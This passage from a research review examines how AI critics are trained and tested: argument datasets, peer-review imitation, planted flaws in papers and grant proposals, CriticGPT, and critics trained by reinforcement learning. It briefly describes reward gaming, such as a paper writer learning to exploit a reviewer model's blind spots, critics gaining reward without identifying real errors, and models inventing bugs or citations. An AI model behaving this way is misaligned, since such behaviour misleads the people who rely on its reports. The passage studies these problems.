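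The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 on Arguinas and then on each of seven critical-thinking tasks. They left out the deliberately fallacious arguments, which had lowered later scores. The table shows the improvement over training on the task alone, in percentage points of accuracy or F1:

| Task | Gain with 4 billion parameters | Gain with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Legal argument reasoning | 11.3 | 8.2 |
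| Logical reading comprehension | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Choosing the right warrant | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Judging arguments from r/ChangeMyView | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Rating argument quality | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Predicting whether an argument is novel | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Judging convincingness | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The average gain was 3.6 points for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger one. Some of this gain came from the arguments themselves rather than the reconstructions. On reading comprehension, the smaller model gained 4.9 points from the full dataset and 4.2 from the Arguinas texts alone. On the legal task, the texts alone gave it only 1.4 points, while two older reconstruction datasets gave it more than 8, so the larger gain there seems to come from practice in laying out premises.

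The warrant task is the one Niven and Kao criticised. Gains on its original version would be weaker evidence because every model in the comparison could also learn the cue words.

Ryu and colleagues also trained two models that could already follow instructions, then tested them on the seven tasks without further training. Scores rose in 11 of 14 comparisons, but one model lost almost four points on the legal task. A capable model may have less to gain from this kind of training.

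### From analysis to counterargument

In all seven tasks, the model chooses an answer or gives a rating rather than writing a critique. Ajjour and colleagues included writing as one of the 46 argumentation tasks in their benchmark. They trained Mistral-22B to write counterarguments to posts on r/ChangeMyView, and hired annotators rated the results for 50 posts on a five-point scale. The model averaged 3.49 for how well it countered the post when it had trained on this task, and 2.81 when it had trained only on the other tasks.

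The researchers then tested which preparation worked best by training the same model on one group of skills at a time, such as argument mining or judging quality, before training it on counterarguments. Argument mining scored highest, at 0.803, and the other groups scored between 0.799 and 0.801. A model that skipped the preparation scored 0.825. The score measures similarity to a counterargument that a person wrote, so a good objection that nobody had thought of would score too low. Still, the experiment gives no sign that learning to analyse arguments makes a model better at answering them.

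The benchmark also shows that models can be good at one kind of analysis and poor at another. Llama 3.3, which did well at choosing warrants, scored at most 0.51 at naming which of 13 fallacies a sentence contained. When asked whether one argument was better or worse than another, Mistral-22B answered "better" in 89% of cases, so it often seemed not to be comparing them.

### Choosing what to attack

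A critic also has to choose which part of an argument to attack. *Detecting Attackable Sentences in Arguments* (Jo, Bang and colleagues, 2020) studied this choice on r/ChangeMyView, where challengers often quote the sentence they are disputing. The researchers recorded which sentences challengers attacked and which of those attacks led to a delta. Successful challengers were 1.5 times as likely as unsuccessful ones to quote specific sentences.

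In a sample of 156 attacks, challengers objected that the sentence they targeted was false in only 12%. More often, they wrote that it was true but didn't support the main claim (19%), that it overlooked cases pointing the other way (18%), or that it had exceptions (17%). A critic who checks facts one at a time would miss the most common objection, which is about how the sentence relates to the main claim.

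Challengers were not especially good at choosing targets. They favoured negative and subjective sentences, but attacks on these were no more likely to succeed. Sentences with a citation had about half the usual odds of being attacked, but attacks on them had 17% higher odds of success. Perhaps people change their minds when evidence they trusted turns out to be weak, or perhaps only well-informed challengers dispute cited claims. Either way, a model that learned to copy the typical challenger would often attack the wrong sentence.

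Jo and colleagues trained BERT to pick one sentence from each post in which at least one attack had succeeded. It picked a successfully attacked sentence 28% of the time, about as often as three undergraduates did. Picking the longest sentence worked 22% of the time and picking at random 19%. BERT's lead of six percentage points over picking the longest sentence shows that it needed little understanding to match the students. The task didn't require BERT to give a reason for its choice, and picking a flawed sentence counted as a mistake if nobody had quoted it.

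### Asking critical questions

Argument theory offers a more systematic way to find weak points. Everyday arguments tend to follow patterns, known as argumentation schemes, and each scheme comes with standard critical questions. If someone argues that sunscreen is unnecessary in May because Dr. Smith says so, the listener should ask whether Dr. Smith is an expert in skin care and whether other experts agree. If someone argues for a plan because it serves a goal, the listener should ask whether the goal conflicts with others, whether another plan would work better, and what side effects the plan would have. Alignment proposals are mostly arguments of this second kind, but the standard questions would fit any of them, so a critic has to add details specific to the proposal to make a question worth answering.

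Early models struggled to write useful critical questions about arguments. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, had two 13-billion-parameter models write 495 questions about passages from political debates. Only 28% were relevant and could weaken an argument in the passage. Among the rest, 66 were too general, 50 introduced concepts that weren't in the text, and 46 attacked positions the speaker didn't hold. Others asked for information that couldn't affect the argument. When the prompt included a definition of critical questions, the share of overly general questions from one model rose from zero to a third, perhaps because the model imitated the general form of such questions and relied less on the passage.

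The same researchers later built a larger test, described in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025), with about 5,000 questions on 220 passages. Journalists and fact-checkers marked a question as useful if its answer could challenge one of the passage's arguments. Eleven models each wrote three questions per passage for 34 test passages. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote useful questions about 57% of the time, averaged over three automatic scoring methods whose results ranged from 50% to 63%. These figures are probably a little low, because the scoring missed some useful questions. All eleven models are also well behind current ones.

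Half of the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such as "What evidence does [speaker] provide to support the claim that [claim]?" Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on a similar template but chose better claims. The template is easy to learn, so the skill lies in finding the claim that most needs evidence.

Models were even worse at judging the questions. When they applied the annotators' guidelines directly, their agreement with people never exceeded 0.1, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead matched each new question to a similar one that people had already labelled, agreement reached 0.57. A trainer who used judgements based on the guidelines alone as a reward would mostly reward noise. Cooper and colleagues' method for scoring critiques also relies on existing expert ratings.

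*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a procedure that leaves less room for formulas. A judge model identifies which scheme an argument about a moral dilemma follows, then rewrites that scheme's questions to refer to the people, actions and stakes involved, without adding facts. The quality of the questions therefore depends on identifying the right scheme. On a task with seven schemes, the three models that Ajjour and colleagues examined closely scored at most about 0.33 out of 1, though stronger models may do better.

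### Which tasks require the structure

A model can pass several of these tasks without representing how an argument fits together. Changes to the tasks could close off the easy routes:

| Task | What a model can use instead | What would make structure matter |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a sentence is an argument | Topic words | Arguments and non-arguments that share their content words |
| Deciding which side a sentence supports | Words typical of each side | Implicit criticism and arguments that borrow the other side's terms |
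| Choosing a warrant | Words such as "not" | Twins with a negated claim |
| Picking a sentence to attack | Length and topic | A stated reason, which someone checks against the main claim |
| Writing a critical question | A template | Credit only if a possible answer would weaken the conclusion |
| Reconstructing an argument | A catch-all premise that makes any argument valid | A check that the author relies on each premise |

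As it stands, reconstruction comes closest to requiring a model to use an argument's structure, because the model has to produce the missing premises itself. The twins are the most useful idea for testing a critic, since they can be adapted to whole proposals. Suppose a tester changes one detail of the invented proposal, replacing the checker that was a copy of the writer with a different model, trained on different data and tested on the errors the writer tends to make. Almost every word stays the same, but the objection about shared gaps becomes much weaker. A critic that raises it against both versions has probably learned to associate it with words like "checker", while one that raises it only against the original has at least noticed the detail the objection depends on.

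## What models learn by imitating human reviewers

Scientific peer review is the largest store of expert critiques of particular texts, so it is a good place to test what a model learns by imitation. The large machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS publish reviews on the website OpenReview. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus et al., 2026) collected about 210,000 of these reviews, covering nearly 55,000 papers. A typical review has a section on the paper's weaknesses, and the reviewer usually works in the field.

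Rejected papers make up only about 5% of the collection's NeurIPS part, so a model trained on it would learn from few critiques that contributed to a rejection. Some recent reviews also aren't purely human. Żurawicki and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 16.9% of reviews at top AI conferences show signs of AI editing. Most of the papers report finished experiments, whereas an alignment proposal often describes work that nobody has done. Grant proposals are closer in this respect, but they are confidential, so few researchers can study them.

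### What the training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning on reviews works by reducing a number called the loss, which is the negative sum of the log probabilities of the words in each recorded review:

loss = −Σ log p(wₜ | paper, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the word at position t in the review, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading the paper and the earlier words. A word adds nothing to the loss if its probability was 1, and adds more the lower its probability was. The formula has no term for whether the review is right.

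A 400-word review of the invented proposal about the writer and the checker might use 20 words to name the substantive flaw: "The checker is a copy of the writer, so it will miss the errors that come from their shared training." The other 380 summarise the proposal, praise its motivation, ask for more detail and recommend a score. If, before training, the model gives each of these 380 ordinary words a probability of 10% and each of the 20 flaw words a probability of 1%, an ordinary word adds 2.3 to the loss and a flaw word adds 4.6 (using natural logarithms).

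| | Loss from the 380 ordinary words | Loss from the 20 flaw words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 875 | 92 | 967 |
| The model doubles the probability of every ordinary word | 612 | 92 | 704 |
| The model predicts the flaw perfectly and learns nothing else | 875 | 0 | 875 |

Doubling the probability of the ordinary words cuts the loss by 27%, while predicting the flaw perfectly cuts it by less than 10%. A model can therefore reduce its loss a lot by learning how reviews sound.

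These numbers are made up, and real words differ widely in how much they contribute to the loss. If each flaw word had started with a probability of one in a million, predicting all 20 with certainty would have cut the loss by 276, slightly more than the 263 from doubling the probabilities of the other words. Some of the ordinary words also depend on content, since a model has to follow a proposal to predict its summary. And once a model has learned the conventions, content accounts for more of the remaining loss, so further training does push it somewhat to anticipate the objection.

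A second problem is that, even with unlimited data, a model trained to imitate reviewers would repeat their mistakes about as often as they make them. Reviewers of the same paper write different things, and the model gets the lowest average loss by matching how often they write each one. If a third of reviewers misread a certain kind of proof, a perfect imitator would give the same misreading a third of the time.

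### What fine-tuned reviewers gain

The best-known model trained this way is OpenReviewer. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. Żurawicki and colleagues compared its reviews of 1,000 papers with reviews of the same papers by four general-purpose models that received only a prompt. For the papers from 2025, they split each review into separate points and used another model to count how many of the weaknesses noted by human reviewers also appeared in the AI review.

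| Reviewer | Average length in words | Reading ease (higher is easier) | Weaknesses listed | Share of human-noted weaknesses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 532 | 39.1 | 5.6 | – |
| OpenReviewer (fine-tuned) | 678 | 38.3 | 6.3 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (prompted) | 637 | 13.7 | 4.3 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B (prompted) | 898 | 15.0 | 7.1 | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (prompted) | 1,120 | 20.1 | 6.9 | 84% |
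| GPT-5 (prompted) | 1,449 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 93% |

OpenReviewer writes much more like a human reviewer than the prompted models do. It refers to specific figures, sections and equations about as often as people do, and discusses the mathematics in 40% of its reviews, compared with 43% of human ones. It also gives formal citations, which the prompted models never did. Database searches confirmed 33% of its citations and 35% of people's, but a person's unconfirmed citation may just be badly formatted, while a model's may refer to a paper that doesn't exist.

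OpenReviewer came second to last at covering the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of about the same size, covered 84% of them with a list only slightly longer. The comparison did not include the Llama model without its training on reviews, so that training may have improved OpenReviewer's coverage. But while 79,000 reviews evidently taught it the style, they were not enough to make a small model competitive at finding what reviewers find.

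The coverage figures favour long lists, because a model that makes ten complaints is more likely to include a given complaint than a model that makes four. The researchers used Gemma 3 12B, one of the models they were testing, to decide what counted as a match. They did not check whether any of the weaknesses were real.

Wu and colleagues similarly write that supervised fine-tuning in this field mainly teaches stylistic and structural conventions, though they credit it with some other gains. Researchers turned to fine-tuning because prompted models tended to write generic, overly positive feedback and ignore the required format. One system, Reviewer2, uses two models trained on about 99,000 reviews. The first lists the aspects of a paper that deserve comment, and the second writes a review that addresses them, which makes the review more detailed and wider in scope.

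Later systems add reinforcement learning, so what they learn depends on the reward. Remor's reward combines several qualities, including criticism, relevance and suggestions that the author can act on. A reward like this can make a review less shallow, but a false objection can also be critical, relevant and easy to act on. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also describes Remor as guided by surface metrics such as METEOR, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference. Rewarding matching wording would bring back the weakness of imitation. ReviewRL rewards both the quality of the review and the consistency of its rating.

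CycleResearcher trains a reviewer model to mimic human scores, then uses that model's scores to reward another model for writing papers. This risks over-optimization, where the second model learns to write papers with flaws the reviewer model tends to miss.

Two other systems train on authors' replies to reviewers. RbtAct uses these replies, called rebuttals, to learn which review comments lead to action, and GoodPoint uses them to identify comments that are both valid and actionable. An author's concession, like a delta, is some evidence of a substantive flaw, but authors want their papers accepted and may concede a doubtful objection to keep a reviewer happy.

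### Prompted models beside human reviewers

Most comparisons of model and human reviews have used prompted models, so they show what a fine-tuned critic would have to improve on. Li and colleagues collected 6,495 human reviews of 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, and sorted the papers into good, borderline and weak by their review scores. They then prompted GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B to review the same papers. A separate program counted scientific terms, such as the names of methods, tasks and metrics, in each section of a review.

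GPT-4o used 59% fewer of these terms than people did in the weaknesses section, but 16% more in the strengths section for good papers at ICLR 2025. People used 50% more terms for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o used only 5.7% more. The other models showed similar patterns.

Counting terms measures criticism only indirectly. The objection about the copied checker needs hardly any technical vocabulary, and a reviewer could name a dozen methods without finding a fault. The models are also old, and newer ones no longer seem to criticize too little. In the comparison by Żurawicki and colleagues, GPT-5 listed nearly twice as many weaknesses as people did. Newer models differ from people more in which weaknesses they list than in how many.

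Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared human reviews with those by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model reviewed 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, including 100 selected for talks, 100 accepted as posters and 100 rejected. The researchers grouped the weaknesses that human and AI reviewers identified into 14 themes. Models complained more often that a paper hadn't compared its method with enough existing ones, while people more often raised the cost of computing.

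The complaint about missing comparisons can be correct and important, but it also fits a large share of machine-learning papers. It is a surface objection unless the reviewer names the comparison that would change the conclusion, and grouping complaints by theme doesn't show whether the reviewer did. The complaint about cost may come from experience, since people who have run such experiments know which methods are too expensive to use.

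All three models gave higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones, so they could tell better papers from worse ones to some extent. None of them rated the papers chosen for talks above the posters, although the human reviewers did. The comparison slightly favors the human reviewers, because the conference based its selection partly on their ratings.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a model to label each weakness that reviews raised, according to the part of the paper it addressed and the quality it questioned. Human reviewers concentrated on clarity and novelty. GPT-5.1 and the researchers' own system, Multi-Layered Review, put more weight on validity, meaning whether the claims and methods are sound. Multi-Layered Review prompts Claude Sonnet 4 to outline a paper, read it closely, and then write a review. AgentReview, an older system in which models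 play reviewers, authors and conference officials, came closest to the human pattern. It scored 0.058 on a scale where 0 means an identical mix of weaknesses, while Multi-Layered Review scored 0.164.

AgentReview resembles human reviewers more closely than the other system does, but resemblance is not a good measure of how well a system critiques. The same researchers also tested both systems on errors whose locations they knew.

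### Planted flaws in papers

A planted-flaw test needs no human reviews, because the tester knows what the critic should find. For their test, Teo and colleagues had a model map 257 conference papers as networks of claims, evidence and methods. They then altered one passage at a time so that it contradicted the rest of the paper. This gave 1,164 altered versions, some with a main claim changed and others with a detail changed several steps away from a main claim in the network.

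Multi-Layered Review caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. AgentReview, which was also in the comparison, chose weaknesses more like those human reviewers choose but was much worse at catching errors. Part of the gap came from the underlying models, because the older systems ran on versions of GPT. One of them improved considerably when the researchers ran it on Claude Sonnet 4, but it still did worse than Multi-Layered Review.

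Every system did worse on contradictions further from the main claims. This is encouraging for a critic that has to recognise central flaws, but it may simply be because papers tend to repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so an error that contradicts one of them clashes with more of the text. The scoring was also generous, since Multi-Layered Review wrote four reviews of each paper, needed to catch the error in only one, and was not penalised for false alarms.

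Real errors were much harder to find than planted ones. On a set of withdrawn papers whose authors had explained what was wrong, Multi-Layered Review raised a similar problem in 26% of cases and exactly the same problem in 16%, compared with 18% and 6% for AgentReview. Some of the misses are debatable. One author wrote only that Lemma 9 was flawed, and the review doubted the algorithm in that lemma, but the judge model did not accept this as an exact match. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and theoretical physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning. The planted errors were probably also easier to spot, since people who read 50 of them found that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

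A contradiction is also only one kind of flaw. The copied checker contradicts nothing else in the invented proposal, so a critic needs outside knowledge to object to it. A system could catch every planted contradiction and still lack that knowledge.

### Planted flaws in grant proposals

Reviewing grant proposals is closer to what alignment needs, because the reviewer judges a plan before anyone carries it out. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) obtained six computer-science proposals submitted to a British research funder. They devised 42 kinds of flaw and planted them across the six proposals. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that they ran on their own machines to keep the proposals confidential, then reviewed the flawed versions. Three other models voted on whether each review had found the planted flaw.

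The reviews found 21.2% of the flaws. The model read the whole proposal at once in one set-up and one group of sections at a time in another. The table gives the share of flaws the model clearly identified in each set-up, calculated from the study's counts.

| What the researchers damaged | Example | Whole proposal | By section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | The call asks for something the proposal doesn't offer | 35% | 53% |
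| Funding | An inflated budget, or costs without a justification | 26% | 36% |
| Timeline | Tasks squeezed into too little time | 21% | 27% |
| Team | A key person is missing | 7% | 11% |
| Impact | Irrelevant partners, or missing outcomes | 4% | 30% |
| Clarity | Vague methods, or unexplained abbreviations | 1% | 15% |

Reading the documents section by section helped with every kind of flaw, which suggests that their length caused some of the misses. A more elaborate set-up, in which five characters such as a "Methodological Sceptic" wrote reviews and ranked each other's, did no better than a single reading.

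The high score for fit with the funding call needs careful interpretation, because the researchers made those changes to the call, not the proposal. They suspect that training on many such calls helped the model detect unusual ones. If so, its best result came partly from familiarity with funding calls. Few alignment proposals follow a standard form, so this kind of familiarity would be less useful for critiquing them.

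The model did worst on clarity. It never noticed when the researchers removed connecting words or tampered with abbreviations. In their view, a language model learns to work out what an unclear passage probably means, so it repairs the text without mentioning the problem. Missing an unexplained abbreviation does little harm, but a critic who silently filled in a vague step, such as the one an entrant in ARC's contest left to future experts, would miss the main objection to the proposal.

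The model also struggled to notice when a team lacked the people to do the work. To notice this, a reviewer may have to consider what the whole plan would require, rather than check each passage for faults.

These results come from one small model and six proposals from a single university, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. The order of the categories is more informative, although it may partly reflect how subtle the researchers' edits were. When the model read whole proposals, only 14% of the variation in its scores came from differences between the proposals, and the rest was noise between runs. The proposals' share rose to 50% when the model read them section by section. A trainer who used such scores as a reward would need to average many of them.

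People who had long reviewed for the funder also rated the points that the models raised about the original proposals. They found most of the points valid, but the models often dwelt on compliance issues, such as data protection, where human reviewers only noted that the applicants had dealt with them. Many of these compliance points are probably true but not central.

### When human reviewers disagree

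Human reviews aren't ground truth, though several of these comparisons treat them that way. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A model that disagrees with a reviewer may therefore be no less accurate than a second reviewer.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared individual criticisms in reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. A second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points that the first had made, and an AI reviewer raised 27.1%. By this measure, current models match human reviewers about as well as another human does. The AI figure is far below the 93% that Żurawicki and colleagues report for GPT-5. However, the studies cover different subjects, Kim and colleagues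 limited each AI review to five points, and the studies probably differ in how similar two points must be to count as a match. Coverage figures from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

Low overlap does not show how valuable the other points are. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in economics and social science, has unusually good material for studying this question. Its managers condense the experts' critiques into a list of key issues and mark some as "necessary" to address. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared these lists with the issues that GPT-5.2 Pro found in 14 of the same papers. The model found nearly every listed issue in some papers, but in others it missed important concerns or raised points that were not on the list.

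The comparison doesn't show whether those additional points were valid, because it counts a point as a hit only if it matches the managers' list. *Results*, an online supplement, warns that individual experts may have made some of the unmatched points, which the managers then left out. The others could be mistakes or real flaws that every expert overlooked. Even the hits are less certain because GPT-5.2 Pro judged whether its own critiques matched the list.

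How authors respond to a critique is better evidence of whether it was right. Klotzbücher and colleagues tracked 57 of The Unjournal's human evaluations. Authors responded formally to 16 of them, and in at least five cases they clearly revised the paper in response. Records like these could supply training labels, but very few exist, and authors may ignore a valid point because the revision would be too much work.

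Kim and colleagues used a more direct method, asking experts to rate criticisms written by people and by three AI reviewers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own fields, judging whether each was correct, whether it mattered and whether it came with enough evidence. These questions are close to asking whether an objection is true, central and specific.

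On all three questions combined, GPT-5.2 scored 60%, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48%. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same as the best human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

The advantage may come from testing authors' code, which few human reviewers have time to do. One AI criticism was that a step in a chemistry simulation could break down when the training examples became too similar. The review included quotations from the paper, the authors' code and the documentation of the software they used, along with a report that running the step on such a case produced an error. A human reviewer of the same paper suggested a comparison with another simulation method but offered no evidence of this kind.

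The scoring may favour the AI reviewers somewhat. They made about four points per paper, while people made about nine, and a reviewer who lists only the most important problems will have a higher average. The AI reviewers' points also came in a fixed format with quotations, which may have helped them on the question about evidence. An alignment proposal that exists only as an argument has no code to run, so a critic would lose one of its best sources of evidence.

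Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from understanding a subfield's methods poorly, losing track of material spread over long documents, or exaggerating minor issues. The AI reviewers also overlapped more with each other (21% between pairs) than people did (3%), so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The 60% score covers all of GPT-5.2's criticisms, so the rate for this quarter could be higher or lower, but it is unlikely that all the criticisms in this quarter were wrong. Kim and colleagues used general-purpose models with access to the papers' files and did not fine-tune them to reproduce reviews. If they had trained GPT-5.2 on the human reviews of these papers, the training would have discouraged criticisms that no reviewer had made, including correct ones, because making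 them would never have lowered the loss.

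## Training critics on whether their critiques help

Trainers can reward a critic for what its critiques achieve rather than for resembling human reviewers. Researchers have measured this by checking whether a person finds more flaws with the critique's help, whether the work improves after revision, or whether the critique names a flaw the tester already knows about.

A critic could do well on all three without writing a substantive critique. Suppose it is critiquing the invented proposal about the writer and the checker. If it gives a reader eight complaints as minor as the one about the budget, and the reader copies them down, the reader is credited with finding eight more flaws. If it writes only that the checker needs more thought, a capable author may reread that part, notice the problem with using a copy, and fix it without further help. If the tester is looking for an objection to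 the copied checker, a list of forty possible problems will probably include it.

### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which people wrote critiques of a model's summaries and the model learned to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers measured whether critiques helped people by counting the flaws they found, but used this measure only for testing, not for training.

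In the test, raters listed every fault they could find in a summary of a long text. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them. Raters working alone found faults in 54% of the model's own summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. Raters who saw the critiques found faults in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Minor complaints increased the most. Raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

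To check whether raters had listed more critiques only by accepting bad ones, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Raters found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when raters had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra critiques were about as good as the rest. This is decent evidence of real help, although the task was fairly easy for people. Two raters comparing critiques agreed on the better one only about 75% of the time.

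To measure the gap between noticing flaws and explaining them, the researchers had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of which summary was more likely to be flawed. The other used the model's critiques, with people deciding how serious each valid one was. Choosing by the estimates gave better summaries than choosing by the critiques, so the estimates contained information that the critiques lacked. That information may not always be knowledge of a specific flaw, because a model could recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary has faults. On addition problems and reading comprehension, choosing by the critiques gave better results.

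### Bugs that people inserted

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code and from imitation to reinforcement learning. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4.

To train CriticGPT, researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. Each contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, left out anything serious, or contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

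A contractor who knows the bug can quickly tell which critiques missed it, while one who doesn't has to work out whether an obscure claim is true and may be swayed by style. The researchers also trained critics on programs without inserted bugs. Contractors agreed with each other less when rating critiques of these programs, and the resulting critics did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect that the noisier ratings produced a worse reward model.

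CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. By a rough extrapolation, matching CriticGPT without its special training would have taken about 30 times as much computing power in pretraining.

The study also used bugs that ChatGPT made by itself. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model critiques of these bugs to human critiques in 63% of cases. OpenAI's summary of the study gives the same figure for how often raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's, so it is unclear which comparison the 63% refers to.

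The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch the bug. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, and all the models invented or inflated problems far more often than people did. The researchers controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest total:

total = reward model's score + b × number of passages criticised

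Suppose one critique discusses two passages and scores 3.0, while another discusses five and scores 2.4. If b adds 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique ranks higher, 3.2 to 2.9, but raising b to 0.3 puts the longer one ahead, 3.9 to 3.6. McAleese and colleagues could adjust b to make the critic more cautious or more thorough, but they didn't know which setting would be best for training other models. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and deleted its weaker comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

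The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters who saw no critique did so in only 6%. The critic may have found real flaws outside the subject it trained on. But these answers had no inserted flaw to check against, so some raters may have given in to a confident critique.

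### Rewarding successful revisions

Many programming problems come with tests that a correct program must pass, so training a critic on them doesn't require raters. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model write a program, a critic comment on it, and the first model revise it. The critic received a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

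For each program, the critic wrote several critiques, and training compared their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If one critique in four leads to a passing program, the average is 0.25. The successful critique gets an advantage of about 1.7 and becomes more likely, while the other three get about −0.6 and become less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program. Training therefore concentrates on programs where the choice of critique seems to matter.

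The table shows results on a set of difficult competition problems, as percentages of all problems:

| Source of the critique | Wrong programs corrected | Right programs spoiled | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | – | – | 7.88 |
| The untrained model | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Critic after supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
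| The same critic, three rounds | 8.12 | 0.85 | 15.15 |

The critic was fine-tuned on critiques that a model had written after seeing the test results. This training led to more corrections, but the critic also broke nearly as many correct programs, so overall it did no better than the untrained model. Reinforcement learning helped mostly by reducing the number of correct programs the critic broke.

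A critic's behavior depends on the exact reward used to train it. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried several rewards on school mathematics problems. When the reward depended on whether the revised answer was right, the critic became too cautious, spoiling fewer right answers but not getting much better at correcting wrong ones. Another reward gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for leaving a right one intact. This led the critic to correct more answers but also raised the risk of spoiling right ones. With each reward, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

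Xi and colleagues solved this by first rewarding the critic only for correctly saying whether an answer was right. They then kept that reward and added the one for a successful revision. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this improved results by 9.0% on tasks like those in training and by 5.7% on other tasks.

None of these rewards requires the critic to name the actual mistake. A critic could earn them by solving the problem itself and passing on the solution, or by prompting a capable model to look again. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) pauses an AI agent's task midway, tries several critiques from that same point and compares how the task goes after each. This gives a better estimate of which critique helps, but still doesn't show whether the critique's reasoning is correct.

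In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a draft's improvement is due to the critique, using writing tasks that have no right answer. When they kept the draft and the reviser the same and switched to a larger critic, a judge rated the critiques more highly, but the revisions were hardly better on average. When they kept the critique the same and switched to a larger reviser, the revisions were substantially better. An improvement between drafts may therefore be due more to the reviser than to the critic.

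The critics' own reward comes from a judge model that reads the task, draft, critique and revision together and assesses whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it, and whether that aspect of the draft improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way outperformed an untrained 120-billion-parameter critic, as well as critics whose reward covered only the revision or only the critique. When the writer was trained as well, its score on a writing benchmark rose from 72.3 to 76.7.

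This design could work for alignment proposals because it needs no tests. But a model judges whether the weakness was real, so the critic earns full reward for a false objection if the reviser follows it and the judge accepts it.

### Checking that the reported error exists

A critic can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. They tested separately whether a model could tell that a solution was flawed and whether it could name the error the experts had noted. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling that a solution was flawed, but much worse at naming the error. Experts also read 648 explanations in which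 an older model had correctly judged whether a program worked, and found problems in 323 of them.

Matching an expert's note is an imperfect standard. A doctor who took the medical test named the recorded error in only 34% of the flawed answers. In some of the other answers, the doctor may have named a different real fault or described the same fault in different words.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a second model to check the errors that a critic reports. Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a proof, lists its errors and gives it a score of 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it is fundamentally wrong. Experts had already scored the same proofs. At first, the reward depended on how close the two scores were:

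reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

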